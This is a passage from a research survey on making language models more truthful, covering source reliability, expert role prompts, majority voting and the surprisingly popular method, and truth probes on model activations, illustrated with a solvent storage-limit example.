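Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found a similar effect of past reliability. They trained a model on definitions that linked made-up names to famous people, and marked each definition with one of two random tags. Definitions with one tag always fitted the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, and definitions with the other tag never did. When they then trained the model on new definitions without related questions, it absorbed more of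 those with the reliable tag.

The difference was small, and the data were artificial. One result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that models learn to trust the reliable tag. When asked directly whom a made-up name referred to, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this.

In a variation, the reliable tag was right 95 percent of the time instead of always. The model then relied more on the tag than on whether a definition fitted the other data. A model can apparently pick up the occasional errors of a source with a good record, which is how the handbooks could mislead it about the solvent. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could also gain credibility if enough text seems to support them consistently.

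### Sources named in the prompt

An advisor with web access also has to weigh the sources it reads while answering. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models on this in nearly 670,000 trials. They asked a question with a numerical answer, told the model that a named news outlet had given a figure between a third and three times the true value, and asked for an updated answer. A model that weighed sources sensibly would change its answer more for a reliable outlet, but the size of the change had a correlation of only 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity.

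The models' ignorance about the outlets explains only part of this. When the researchers had models rate each outlet's reliability, the ratings correlated moderately (0.41) with a composite of published ratings. But even when models gave a rating just before reconsidering their answer, the correlation between the outlet's actual reliability and the size of the change in the answer was only 0.09. Larger and newer models were better at accepting figures that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at taking the outlet's reliability into account.

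*ConflictScore* (2026) tried a similar instruction on TruthfulQA with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The score rose from 85.03 to 85.19 when a model judged the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before the answer was rewritten. Models may therefore judge the reliability of sources fairly well but make little use of those judgments.

### Telling a model to be an expert

The usual way to change the speaker is to assign the model a role. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles on nine open models from four families, using 2,410 multiple-choice exam questions. No role significantly improved accuracy over having no role, and some reduced it. A role that matched the subject, such as a lawyer for a law question, beat one that didn't by only about 0.4 percentage points.

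Accuracy rose clearly when Zheng and colleagues picked the best role for each question after seeing the results. They then tried several ways of choosing the role in advance, including classifiers trained for the purpose. None came near the same gain, and most were barely better than choosing at random.

Much of the gain from choosing the best role for each question in hindsight may be luck. Suppose each role has a 2 percent chance of correcting an answer that the model would otherwise get wrong. If the roles acted independently, at least one of the 162 would succeed on 96 percent of such questions (1 − 0.98^162). The roles are surely not independent, so this figure is too high, but it shows that the best role could look impressive without any relevant expertise.

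Most later tests also found little benefit, or a loss. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) re-examined a claim that expert roles drastically improve answers and found an average accuracy gain of 1 percent, which was not statistically significant (p = .21).

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found that giving a model a role reduced its accuracy on MMLU, the exam collection that Zheng and colleagues also used. Accuracy fell from 71.6 percent without a role to 68.0 percent with a very short role description and 66.3 percent with a long one. In one example, Mistral 7B was asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. It correctly answered 35/36 without a role, but in the role of a mathematician it counted nine ways of rolling less than 3, when there is only one.

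Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable recent results in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They tested 20 models on seven benchmarks, combining expert roles with an instruction to think step by step. This combination beat both a plain prompt and a step-by-step prompt without a role in about two-thirds of cases. The most striking improvement was on algebra problems, where Gemma 3 12B went from 23 to 67 percent.

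These figures probably overstate the value of roles. For each model and benchmark, Khan and colleagues reported the role and wording that worked best, without significance tests. Picking the best of several attempts makes role prompts look better even if roles make no difference. Some of the largest changes may also come from the format of the answers. A program looked for a letter or number in each reply and marked the reply wrong if it found none. In the role of a poet, Gemma 2 9B scored 3.9 percent on five-option questions, where random guessing would score 20 percent, so the program must have failed to find an answer in many of its replies.

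The gains on trivia questions, which are more relevant to factual beliefs, were modest. With the best role and wording, GPT-4.1 scored 87.4 percent, compared with 86.4 percent with the step-by-step prompt alone. Across the 20 models, the median gain over the step-by-step prompt was less than one percentage point, and five models did worse.

### Why a role can fail when personas exist

Even if models represent reliable writers, telling them to write as experts helps little, possibly because later training has already selected a truthful persona. In the example with general writers and specialists, suppose this training has raised the specialists' weight to 0.95. The model then gives the true limit 86.5 percent of the time, and a perfect role prompt could add only 3.5 percentage points.

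Khan and colleagues also found, consistent with this explanation, that replacing "expert" with "amateur" lowered the score in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark they tried. On trivia, the drop was 1 to 4 percent. A prompt can apparently lower a model's accuracy more easily than raise it. However, the comparison is biased because they had chosen the roles and wordings that worked best with "expert".

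Kang and colleagues offer a related reason. They argue that later training gives a model a single voice, which makes its personality largely independent of the prompt. The formula's P(source | prompt) would then hardly change with the prompt. They compared seven models before and after later training, using conversations between people and between people and AI systems. Before it, the models assigned human replies about the same probability per word as their own replies, but afterwards they assigned their own a much higher probability. This shows that the range of speakers narrows, but not that the remaining voice is the most truthful.

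Even advanced models can still improve, since trained models endorse some medical myths when a question takes them for granted, but a role prompt may be a poor way to improve them. Kang and colleagues point out that a few traits describe a huge number of different people. "You are a chemist" describes the people who wrote the mistaken handbooks as well as those who wrote the safety bulletins. Long life stories or samples of a person's own conversation identify a speaker more precisely, but Kang and colleagues tested how well models imitate people when given this material, not whether it makes their answers more accurate.

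Role prompts may also make answers sound more expert without making them more correct. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles, and another model graded the answers from 1 to 5. With the most carefully matched roles, the score for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55 and accuracy fell from 4.05 to 4.01. The accuracy scores are themselves uncertain, because the grader may share some of the same misconceptions.

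Finally, most of these tests used questions on which expert and popular texts may agree. If general writers and specialists are both right 80 percent of the time, changing their weights has no effect. The formula predicts a gain only when specialists are right more often, as with a minority-correct belief. None of these studies of expert roles selected questions by counting the correct and incorrect texts in a corpus. Their null results are good evidence against adding "You are an expert" to every prompt, but weaker evidence about the cases where a role should help most.

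### Step-by-step reasoning and other careful prompts

Asking a model to reason step by step has a somewhat better record on facts than giving it an expert role. In the tests by Khan and colleagues, it raised trivia scores for 18 of the 20 models, typically by one or two percentage points. However, GPT-4.1's score on the algebra problems fell from 80 to 68 percent, perhaps partly because of how the program read the answers. Khan and colleagues tested no models trained to reason before answering. The instruction probably helps such models less, since they already do what it asks.

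Ashkinaze and colleagues tested several careful prompts in their experiment with news outlets:

- Step-by-step reasoning made models somewhat better at accepting figures closer to the truth than their own.
- Asking a model to check whether its original answer was correct made it more likely to keep a correct answer when shown a false figure.
- Telling it to combine its own answer with the new evidence in proportion to the outlet's reliability made it more sensitive to reliability, but also made it abandon more correct answers.

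These prompts affect how a model responds to an outside claim. The check on its original answer would be most useful when that answer was right, but it could make the model defend a popular error when the answer was wrong.

A prompt can also ask for misconceptions directly, for example "What do people commonly get wrong about storing this solvent?" In the formula, this should give more weight to writers who correct popular errors, because their articles often open with such a question. The medical claims in the previous section support this indirectly, because models denied them more often when asked about evidence than when asked how a treatment worked. But such a prompt implies that the common answer is wrong even when it is right, so a model may "correct" a true belief.

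Worked examples may call up a truthful persona better than naming a role does. Joshi and colleagues prompted Alpaca with questions and truthful answers from TruthfulQA, without further training. Twenty examples made its answers to other questions substantially more truthful, but ten did not. For the solvent, this would mean showing the advisor twenty popular errors about other chemicals, each with its correction, before asking about the storage limit. That could make the advisor more likely to answer as the writers of safety bulletins would, if the corpus contains any.

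## Telling a correct minority answer from a wrong one

Asking an advisor what people commonly get wrong about the solvent might produce the true limit of 45 °C, or it might produce a forum user's claim that the solvent is safe at 90 °C. Most unpopular claims are wrong, so an advisor that can produce them still needs a way to recognize the few that are right.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose the advisor collects 1,000 minority claims, of which 50 are correct, and has a test that flags 80 percent of the correct claims and 10 percent of the wrong ones. The test flags 40 correct claims and 95 wrong ones. About 30 percent of the flagged claims are correct, so an advisor that acted on every flag would be wrong more than twice as often as it was right.

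A claim starts with odds of 1:19 of being correct. The test flags 80 percent of correct claims and 10 percent of wrong ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by 8, to 8:19. For a flagged claim to have even odds, the test would have to flag at most 4.2 percent of wrong claims while still catching 80 percent of correct ones.

A minority claim is more likely to be correct if it comes from a capable model. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies answered 1,754 benchmark questions and debated each one for two rounds. The debates ended in a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of those (25.5 percent). At that rate, about 73 percent of the flags from the same imaginary test would be correct. An unpopular claim picked at random from the web is presumably much less likely to be right.

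He and colleagues also trained a small classifier to decide when to side with the lone model. It used features of the debate, such as whether the lone model kept its position and whether it introduced new arguments. Of the decisions that turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong, 81.2 percent were improvements. A language model that judged the same debates accepted more correct minority answers than the classifier did, but it also overturned so many correct majorities that overall accuracy fell.

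The classifier had advantages that an advisor might lack. It learned from questions with known answers, and the researchers chose the threshold that maximized its gain on each benchmark. These advantages make the gain on all six benchmarks less surprising.

### Why more votes make a wrong majority more certain

A common way to get a better answer from a model is to ask it the same question many times, at a temperature above zero, and keep the most frequent answer. The reasoning goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 work on majority decisions. If each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, a larger group is more likely to reach the right decision.

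By the same arithmetic, majority voting lowers accuracy when each vote is more likely to be wrong than right. In the earlier case, 30 of 100 texts give the solvent's true limit and the rest share one false limit. One sample at temperature 1 is right 30 percent of the time, a majority of 5 samples 16 percent, and a majority of 25 samples about 2 percent. A user who sees 18 of 25 samples agree on 60 °C may take this as strong evidence about the solvent, when it is only evidence about which answer the model is most likely to give.

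Voting can help when the wrong answers are scattered, as they often are in mathematics. *The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 30 problems from a 2025 American high school competition. A single answer was right 35.7 percent of the time, and a majority vote over eight answers was right 45.9 percent of the time. At least one of the eight was right 61.4 percent of the time, so a perfect way of choosing among them would have added another 15.5 percentage points.

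### Attempts to recover outvoted answers

A better method of choosing among responses can close only part of this gap. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three open reasoning models the same 150 competition mathematics questions and took a majority vote over 16 responses. The vote was right in 78.4 percent of cases, and a correct answer appeared somewhere among the responses in 87.7 percent. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was present only 43 percent of the time, so even a perfect judge choosing among the 16 responses would have left 57 percent of the errors uncorrected.

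Ma and Zhang then generated eight more answers and overrode the vote if enough of them agreed on a different answer. When the same model simply reasoned again, the answer changed in only 1 percent of cases, even with a threshold of five out of eight. When the original vote was wrong, the new responses usually split between several answers (60 percent) or agreed on the same wrong answer (31 percent).

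Having the model write programs and then running them worked better. With a threshold of six out of eight, the programs corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. In a separate test, running a model's programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while asking the model to predict their output never changed an answer. The gain came from only five questions, but it suggests that running the programs added information that more reasoning did not.

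Answers from a second, more accurate model corrected up to 9 errors per 100 cases, but the combination did not reliably beat that model alone. A less accurate second model introduced more errors than it corrected at the two lower thresholds.

*PoTRE* (Kankariya and Arık, 2026) examines correct answers that lost the vote. A model answered each question in four ways: reasoning step by step, planning in stages, choosing among several drafts, and revising an answer in response to a critic. It then read the four answers with their reasoning and chose one. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level problems. The table covers the questions where one of the four answers was right but a wrong answer had more votes, so a majority vote would have scored zero on them.

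| Model | Outvoted correct answers | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 140 | 58 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 170 | 56 | 33% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 206 | 61 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 209 | 46 | 22% |

These rates correspond to the 80 percent in the base-rate example. They don't measure how often the system overturned a correct majority. Kankariya and Arık report a "net accuracy gain" of just over 2 percent for each model, but they calculated it by dividing the number of recovered answers by the total number of questions, without subtracting any correct answers that the system overturned. The recovery rates alone are not impressive, because picking at random among the different answers would recover half of the outvoted correct answers in a three-to-one split and a third in a two-one-one split.

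Overall accuracy is better evidence that the final choice helped. With Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the final choice was right on 49.9 percent of all questions, compared with 48.4 percent for the best single procedure and 46.0 percent for a majority vote over 16 ordinary samples. But when all four answers differed, the choice was little better than chance. One of the four answers from Gemini 3 Flash Preview was correct in 20.7 percent of those cases, so a random pick would have been right about 5 percent of the time. The model chose correctly 5.8 percent of the time.

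A more cautious approach keeps the majority answer unless further evidence builds up against it. Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026), in *ARBITER*, adopted this approach after finding that most direct ways of correcting the vote lowered accuracy. Their method compares the majority answer (1) with the runner-up (2) using a score:

score = log[(*b*₂ + 1)/(*b*₁ + 1)] + *r*_f log[(*f*₂ + 1)/(*f*₁ + 1)] + *r*_g log[(*g*₂ + 1)/(*g*₁ + 1)]

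Here *b* counts the original votes, *f* counts answers the model gives after restating the question, and *g* counts answers it gives when shown one interpretation of the question and asked to solve it again. The weights *r*_f and *r*_g lie between 0 and 1 and shrink when many of the new answers match neither candidate. The runner-up wins if the score is above zero.

In one example, the majority answer led by 18 votes to 4, which contributes −1.34 to the total. The runner-up led by 13 to 8 after restating and by 4 to 0 after the hints, which contribute +0.44 and +1.61 at full weight. The total is +0.71, so the method switches to the runner-up, which is correct.

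On high school mathematics, this approach raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from about 78 to 82 percent, roughly 22 percent of the possible gain. It seems to work best on questions that a model has misread. Restating the question about the solvent would probably not help, because the model understood it but had learned the wrong limit.

### The surprisingly popular answer

An informed minority often knows that most people will disagree with it, and voting discards this knowledge. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) presents a way to use it. The paper's main example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg.

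The method has four steps:

1. Ask each person for an answer, yes or no.
2. Ask each person what percentage of people will say yes.
3. Average these predictions and compare the average with the actual percentage.
4. Choose the answer that more people gave than predicted.

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose 80 percent of people say yes and expect 95 percent to agree. The other 20 percent say no but expect 80 percent to say yes. The average prediction for yes is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 = 92 percent. Only 80 percent say yes, so "no" is more popular than predicted, and the method correctly chooses it.

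Prelec and colleagues explain why this works by comparing the real world with an imaginary one in which Philadelphia is the capital. Suppose 60 percent of people in the real world would say that Philadelphia is the capital, and 90 percent would in the imaginary one. The vote alone can't distinguish the two worlds, because a majority says yes in both. But if people know these two figures and not which world they live in, they will predict a yes vote somewhere between 60 and 90 percent. The actual vote is 60 percent, which is below their predictions.

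The method depends on people who know the right answer also knowing that others don't. If the informed 20 percent wrongly assumed that nearly everyone had heard of Harrisburg, and predicted that only 10 percent would say yes, the average prediction would be 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 10 = 78 percent. The actual share saying yes, 80 percent, would exceed that prediction, so the method would select the wrong answer.

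Across 490 questions put to people, the method made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48 percent on state capitals and 14 percent on general knowledge. Weighting votes by confidence would not have corrected the Philadelphia vote, because people on both sides were about equally confident.

Art questions in the same research show how voting can amplify a shared assumption. Art professionals judged the price of unfamiliar works, and most assumed that expensive works are rare. The average professional had a 30 percent chance of recognizing that a $100,000 work was expensive, but the majority did so only 10 percent of the time. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed to judge a work expensive from 50 to about 25 percent.

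Prelec and colleagues also point out that the method depends on what the respondents know. If the respondents' evidence is misleading, the answer that best fits it may be wrong. The method could therefore recover a minority-correct belief, but it cannot find a truth for which no respondent has evidence.

### Applying it to machines

An ordinary classifier does not predict other classifiers' outputs. In *Machine Truth Serum*, Luo and Liu (2019) therefore trained an extra model for each classifier to predict how many others would agree with it. They report better results than majority voting on standard classification datasets.

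A language model can answer the question directly, but repeated samples from one model, unlike answers from different people, all draw on the same information about the crowd, whether or not they give the true limit. If the model also predicts its own vote shares accurately, there is no difference between predicted and actual shares for the method to use. If everyone in the Philadelphia example had predicted exactly 80 percent, neither answer would have been surprisingly popular.

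*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied a version of the method for use with several models. It estimates each prediction from how often the models agreed on other questions. In a simulation of four models with accuracies between 60 and 90 percent, the method was right on 79.9 percent of two-option questions, compared with 85.1 percent for majority voting. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the method is meant for questions on which most respondents make the same mistake, and the simulated models erred independently and were usually right.

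The researchers had more success giving each model a weight based on its accuracy. With *K* options, a model with accuracy *x* gets a weight of log[(*K* − 1)*x*/(1 − *x*)]. On four-option questions, a model that is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 3.30 and one that is right 60 percent of the time gets 1.50, so the better model can outvote two weaker ones. On questions where at least two of four models chose the same wrong option, weighting raised accuracy from 17.2 to 24.8 percent. The researchers needed the correct answers to select those questions, but they estimated the models' accuracies only from how often the models agreed. A model that often shares the others' mistakes could therefore look more accurate than it is.

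### Polling without a checker

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether polling makes models more truthful. They used five open models with between 4 and 235 billion parameters, and drew 25 samples per question from each, at 25 times the cost of a single answer. They also pooled the models into a group with 125 votes. Their abstract mentions five benchmarks, but they report polling results for four, all with two possible answers:

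- BoolQ, with factual questions (100 used)
- Com2Sense, with questions about common sense (100)
- the yes-or-no questions in HLE (35)
- a new set of forecasting questions about events after the models' training data ended (100)

The researchers compared five rules: a majority vote, the single most confident answer, votes weighted by confidence, votes weighted by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular method. No rule consistently beat a single sample. On BoolQ, majority voting raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b from 74.0 to 79.9 percent but left gpt-oss-120b at 80 percent. On HLE, it lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 28.2 to 25.1 percent. On the forecasting questions, every rule performed at about chance.

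With only 100 questions per benchmark, most of these scores have a margin of error of about 9 points. The study is good evidence against a large, general gain from polling, but it could have missed a gain of a few points.

Some of the apparent harm also needs another explanation. On Com2Sense, single answers from gpt-oss-20b were right 62.5 percent of the time, but its majority vote was right only 38.9 percent. For both figures to hold, the correct answer must have averaged at least 38 percent of the votes on the questions where it lost. Such close votes fit poorly with the researchers' finding that the most common answer rarely changed with temperature. Their program ignored replies it could not read and counted ties as "false", which may have lowered the majority's score.

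The HLE results are even harder to generalize from. The benchmark's makers screened out questions that leading models could answer, so models tend to get its yes-or-no questions wrong. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80 percent of the time there. But individual models' majority votes were right on only about 9 to 29 percent of the questions, so reversing those votes would have scored 71 to 91 percent. The result shows that the surprisingly popular method failed on these 35 questions, but not that the answers it selects are generally wrong.

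The researchers also had each model predict what percentage of language models would answer yes. These predictions closely tracked the actual votes, but the models' confidence in their own answers was only weakly related to whether they were right. A model can therefore be good at predicting other models' answers without identifying which of those answers are right. The surprisingly popular method needs a minority that answers correctly and predicts that it will be outvoted, and the researchers rarely found such a minority among these models.

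The study suggests using predicted agreement to decide which questions need outside evidence. Its conference version, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, also treats agreement among models as a possible warning sign. This could be useful for an advisor, but models also agree on many true answers, so the base-rate problem applies here too. If 5 percent of unanimous answers are wrong, checking all of them means checking 19 correct answers for every wrong one.

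### What a checker changes

Mathematics and programming often allow an external check, such as running code against tests or a formal proof through a proof checker. A correct answer then needs to appear in only one sample. If each sample is right with probability 0.05, the chance that at least one of 25 is right is 1 − 0.95^25, or 72 percent. A reliable checker would find it, while a majority vote would almost certainly choose something else if many of the wrong answers were the same.

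Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the success of polling in mathematics to such checkers. This can't be the whole explanation, because the vote that raised Qwen3-1.7B from 35.7 to 45.9 percent used no checker. Polling probably also helps because wrong answers in mathematics are often scattered. On one set of competition problems that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues examined, the most common wrong answer made up 20 to 63 percent of all wrong answers, depending on the model. Wrong answers can't scatter on a yes-or-no question, which has only one, and one usually dominates when the question involves a popular misconception.

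Training on problems with known answers can also help a model choose better. Zhao and colleagues showed Qwen3-1.7B eight attempts at a problem, asked it to write a final solution, and rewarded it when the result matched the known answer. On the 2025 competition problems, the trained model reached 50.0 percent accuracy, compared with 44.9 percent without this training. Accuracy was lower when the training set included only problems where the majority was wrong (46.1 percent) or kept all the problems where the majority was right (46.7 percent). The model apparently had to learn both when to overrule a majority and when to accept it.

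A laboratory test, or a trustworthy record of one, could settle the solvent's limit, but running a program could not. Training an advisor on factual questions with known answers might help with minority-correct beliefs, as long as the answer key doesn't contain the same error.

### When no sample contains the correct answer

Suppose every sampled answer gives a wrong limit for the solvent. The methods then produce different results:

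| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common wrong limit |
| Vote weighted by accuracy | The wrong limit favoured by the models with the most weight |
| Judge or classifier that picks a sample | One of the wrong limits |
| Surprisingly popular method | A wrong limit that got more votes than predicted |
| Further reasoning or a newly written solution | A new answer, correct only if the model recalls it, works it out or guesses it |
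| Reliable external check | Rejection of every limit, without a replacement |

An answer can be missing from the samples even though the model learned it. If the model gives the true limit with probability 0.02, a set of 16 samples will miss it 72 percent of the time, but a set of 200 will miss it only about 2 percent of the time. Drawing more samples can therefore bring out a minority answer, although a vote would still reject it. More samples don't help in this way when the belief is universally wrong.

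Yes-or-no questions are a partial exception. An advisor that doesn't know the limit is 45 °C can still correctly answer "no" when asked whether 60 °C is safe. That would be enough to stop the agent from warming the tank, provided the advisor had some reason to say "no" to this plan and not to every plan it reviewed.

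## Reading an unspoken correct answer from a model's internal states

Sampling shows only what a model writes. The model performs billions of calculations before writing each token, and their intermediate results may distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one even if the model then writes the wrong one. Researchers look for this information with probes, which are small classifiers trained on these results.

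### How a probe is trained

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. To build a truth probe, a researcher collects statements labelled true or false, runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer, usually at the last token of each statement. The probe converts this list, *h*, into a probability that the statement is true:

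*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *w* · *h* is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its own weight, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce the same kind of −log *p* penalty as in pretraining, but leaves the language model unchanged.

Suppose there were only two activations, with weights 1.5 and −0.5, and *b* were −1. A statement with activations 2 and 1 would get a total of 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which σ converts to 0.82. A statement with activations 0.2 and 1.4 would get a total of −1.4, which σ converts to 0.20. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe rates a statement by how far its activations lie along that direction.

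Researchers deliberately keep probes this simple. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) points out that a more flexible classifier could reach high accuracy by using complicated boundaries that match no interpretable direction in the model. A linear probe succeeds only if a flat boundary separates the two groups.

### Knowledge as ranking

Joshi and colleagues' probes on TruthfulQA read only the question. To choose a storage limit for the solvent, a probe would have to read the question together with each possible answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) built such a probe in *Inside-Out* to test whether models know more facts than they express.

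They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one, score all the answers and compute

*K* = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

*K* depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the model's token probabilities, while internal scores can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average *K* than any external one.

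The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. For each question, they collected the model's most likely answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1. The model did not produce the recorded answer for 64 percent of the questions, so they added it. Another model graded the answers, and a hand check found that it was more than 99 percent accurate.

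The probe learned from 2,000 other questions that the model answered correctly. Each training example paired the model's correct answer with a wrong answer sampled at a high temperature. Gekhman and colleagues left out questions that the model got wrong, because the probe might otherwise have learned to detect whether the model knew the subject instead of which answer was right.

Their example question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table gives Gemma's scores for six answers.

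| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe's scores were useful for comparing answers, but not for judging them individually. It ranked all eight pairs correctly but scored every answer below 0.5, so a simple true-or-false test based on those scores would have rejected them all.

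Across the three models, the probe's average *K* was 40 percent higher than that of the best external score. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. These are relative differences, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40 percent. Asking the model whether a proposed answer was correct beat the other external scores in every test. An advisor can therefore get part of the benefit without access to activations by judging proposed answers as well as generating its own.

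### Answers that never appear in 1,000 samples

On 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. On 9 percent of all questions, the model never produced a correct answer, but the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate. That figure falls to 7.2 percent when counting only questions where the model also gave the true answer a probability below 1 percent.

Luck can explain few of these cases, because each marriage question had more than 200 distinct candidates on average and a random ranking would seldom put the true answer first. The probe also wasn't just choosing the answers the model was most likely to write, since the model was very unlikely to write these true answers. It is harder to rule out that the form of the recorded answers, such as a full official name, made them stand out.

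The practical gain was small because the probe can only choose among the answers it is given. The models' most likely answers were right 21.2 percent of the time, compared with 22.0 percent for a majority vote over the samples and 23.7 percent for the probe's choice from the samples. When the researchers added the missing correct answers to the candidates, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0 percent.

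For the solvent, an advisor could easily score every candidate limit from 20 to 100 °C without waiting for the model to suggest 45. Gekhman and colleagues deliberately chose questions with too many possible answers to list, so their results may understate what a probe could do with a short list of numbers. But they studied obscure facts rather than popular misconceptions, and none of their models had more than 9 billion parameters.

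### Correct answers among less likely tokens

The tokens a model ranks just below its first choice can also be evidence of unspoken knowledge. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, give the example of a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also gives Olympia a high probability. On questions drawn from the DBpedia database, Llama 3 8B's top-ranked token matched the correct answer 17.2 percent of the time, and at least one of its top five did so 57.9 percent of the time.

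This greatly overstates the model's knowledge. A token counted as a match if it shared three consecutive characters with the answer, so "the" would match "Netherlands". Even when a match is genuine, one must still choose the right token from five.

Tao and colleagues got a more useful estimate by blocking the tokens for "unsure", a reply the prompt had allowed. For the best-known DBpedia subjects, correct answers rose from 9.8 to 13.6 percent for Llama 3 8B and from 11.2 to 23.0 percent for Llama 3 70B. Some models do withhold correct answers, but blocking "unsure" presumably brings out wrong guesses too. It also wouldn't help with the solvent, because a model that repeats the handbooks wouldn't answer "unsure".

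### Finding a truth direction without labels

The probes described so far all learned from labels, which can contain the same errors as the corpus. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels and relies instead on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The method turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the activations for both and subtracts the average for all the "Yes" texts or all the "No" texts, so that the final word itself doesn't separate them. It then looks for a probe that gives the two texts probabilities *p*₊ and *p*₋ with the lowest penalty:

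penalty = [*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋)]² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. Without the second term, a probe could make the first zero by always answering 0.5. With *p*₊ = 0.9 and *p*₋ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 for a probe that always answers 0.5.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, this method was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers after an adjustment to balance the two options. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. The method also doesn't identify which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues reported results for whichever choice gave the higher accuracy, although they describe how one could, in principle, choose without labels.

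In one test, which resembled the case of a model repeating errors around it, the prompt began with incorrectly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of the probe on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The misleading prompt changed the model's answers without removing the information that the probe used. Misleading text in the training corpus could do more damage, because the model learns its facts from that text.

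### Other features that fit equally well

Negation is a weak constraint. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether the answer is yes or whether the question mentions a fish, can achieve the lowest possible penalty. Let *f* be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the others, and set *p*₊ = *f* and *p*₋ = 1 − *f*. The probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so both terms of the penalty are zero.

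The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so the researchers ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts that asked whether a film review was positive. Probes trained without labels did no better than chance at judging the reviews, and many learned to detect the added word. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the prompts described Alice's general views without giving her answer. On the articles where those views mattered, almost half of the probes trained by the Burns method learned her opinion. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights.

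The same problem arises with the solvent, where the writers of chemical handbooks take Alice's place. A model may represent both what the handbooks claim and what is true, and the probe may find either. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have this difficulty too, because a character's knowledge can be as consistent as the model's own.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes one repair, which is to group similar pairs of texts and subtract each group's average. This should remove a distracting feature that the group shares. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained with labels on simple facts also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or". This offers some support for such probes, because the result would be harder to explain if they had learned only the topics or wording of their training statements.

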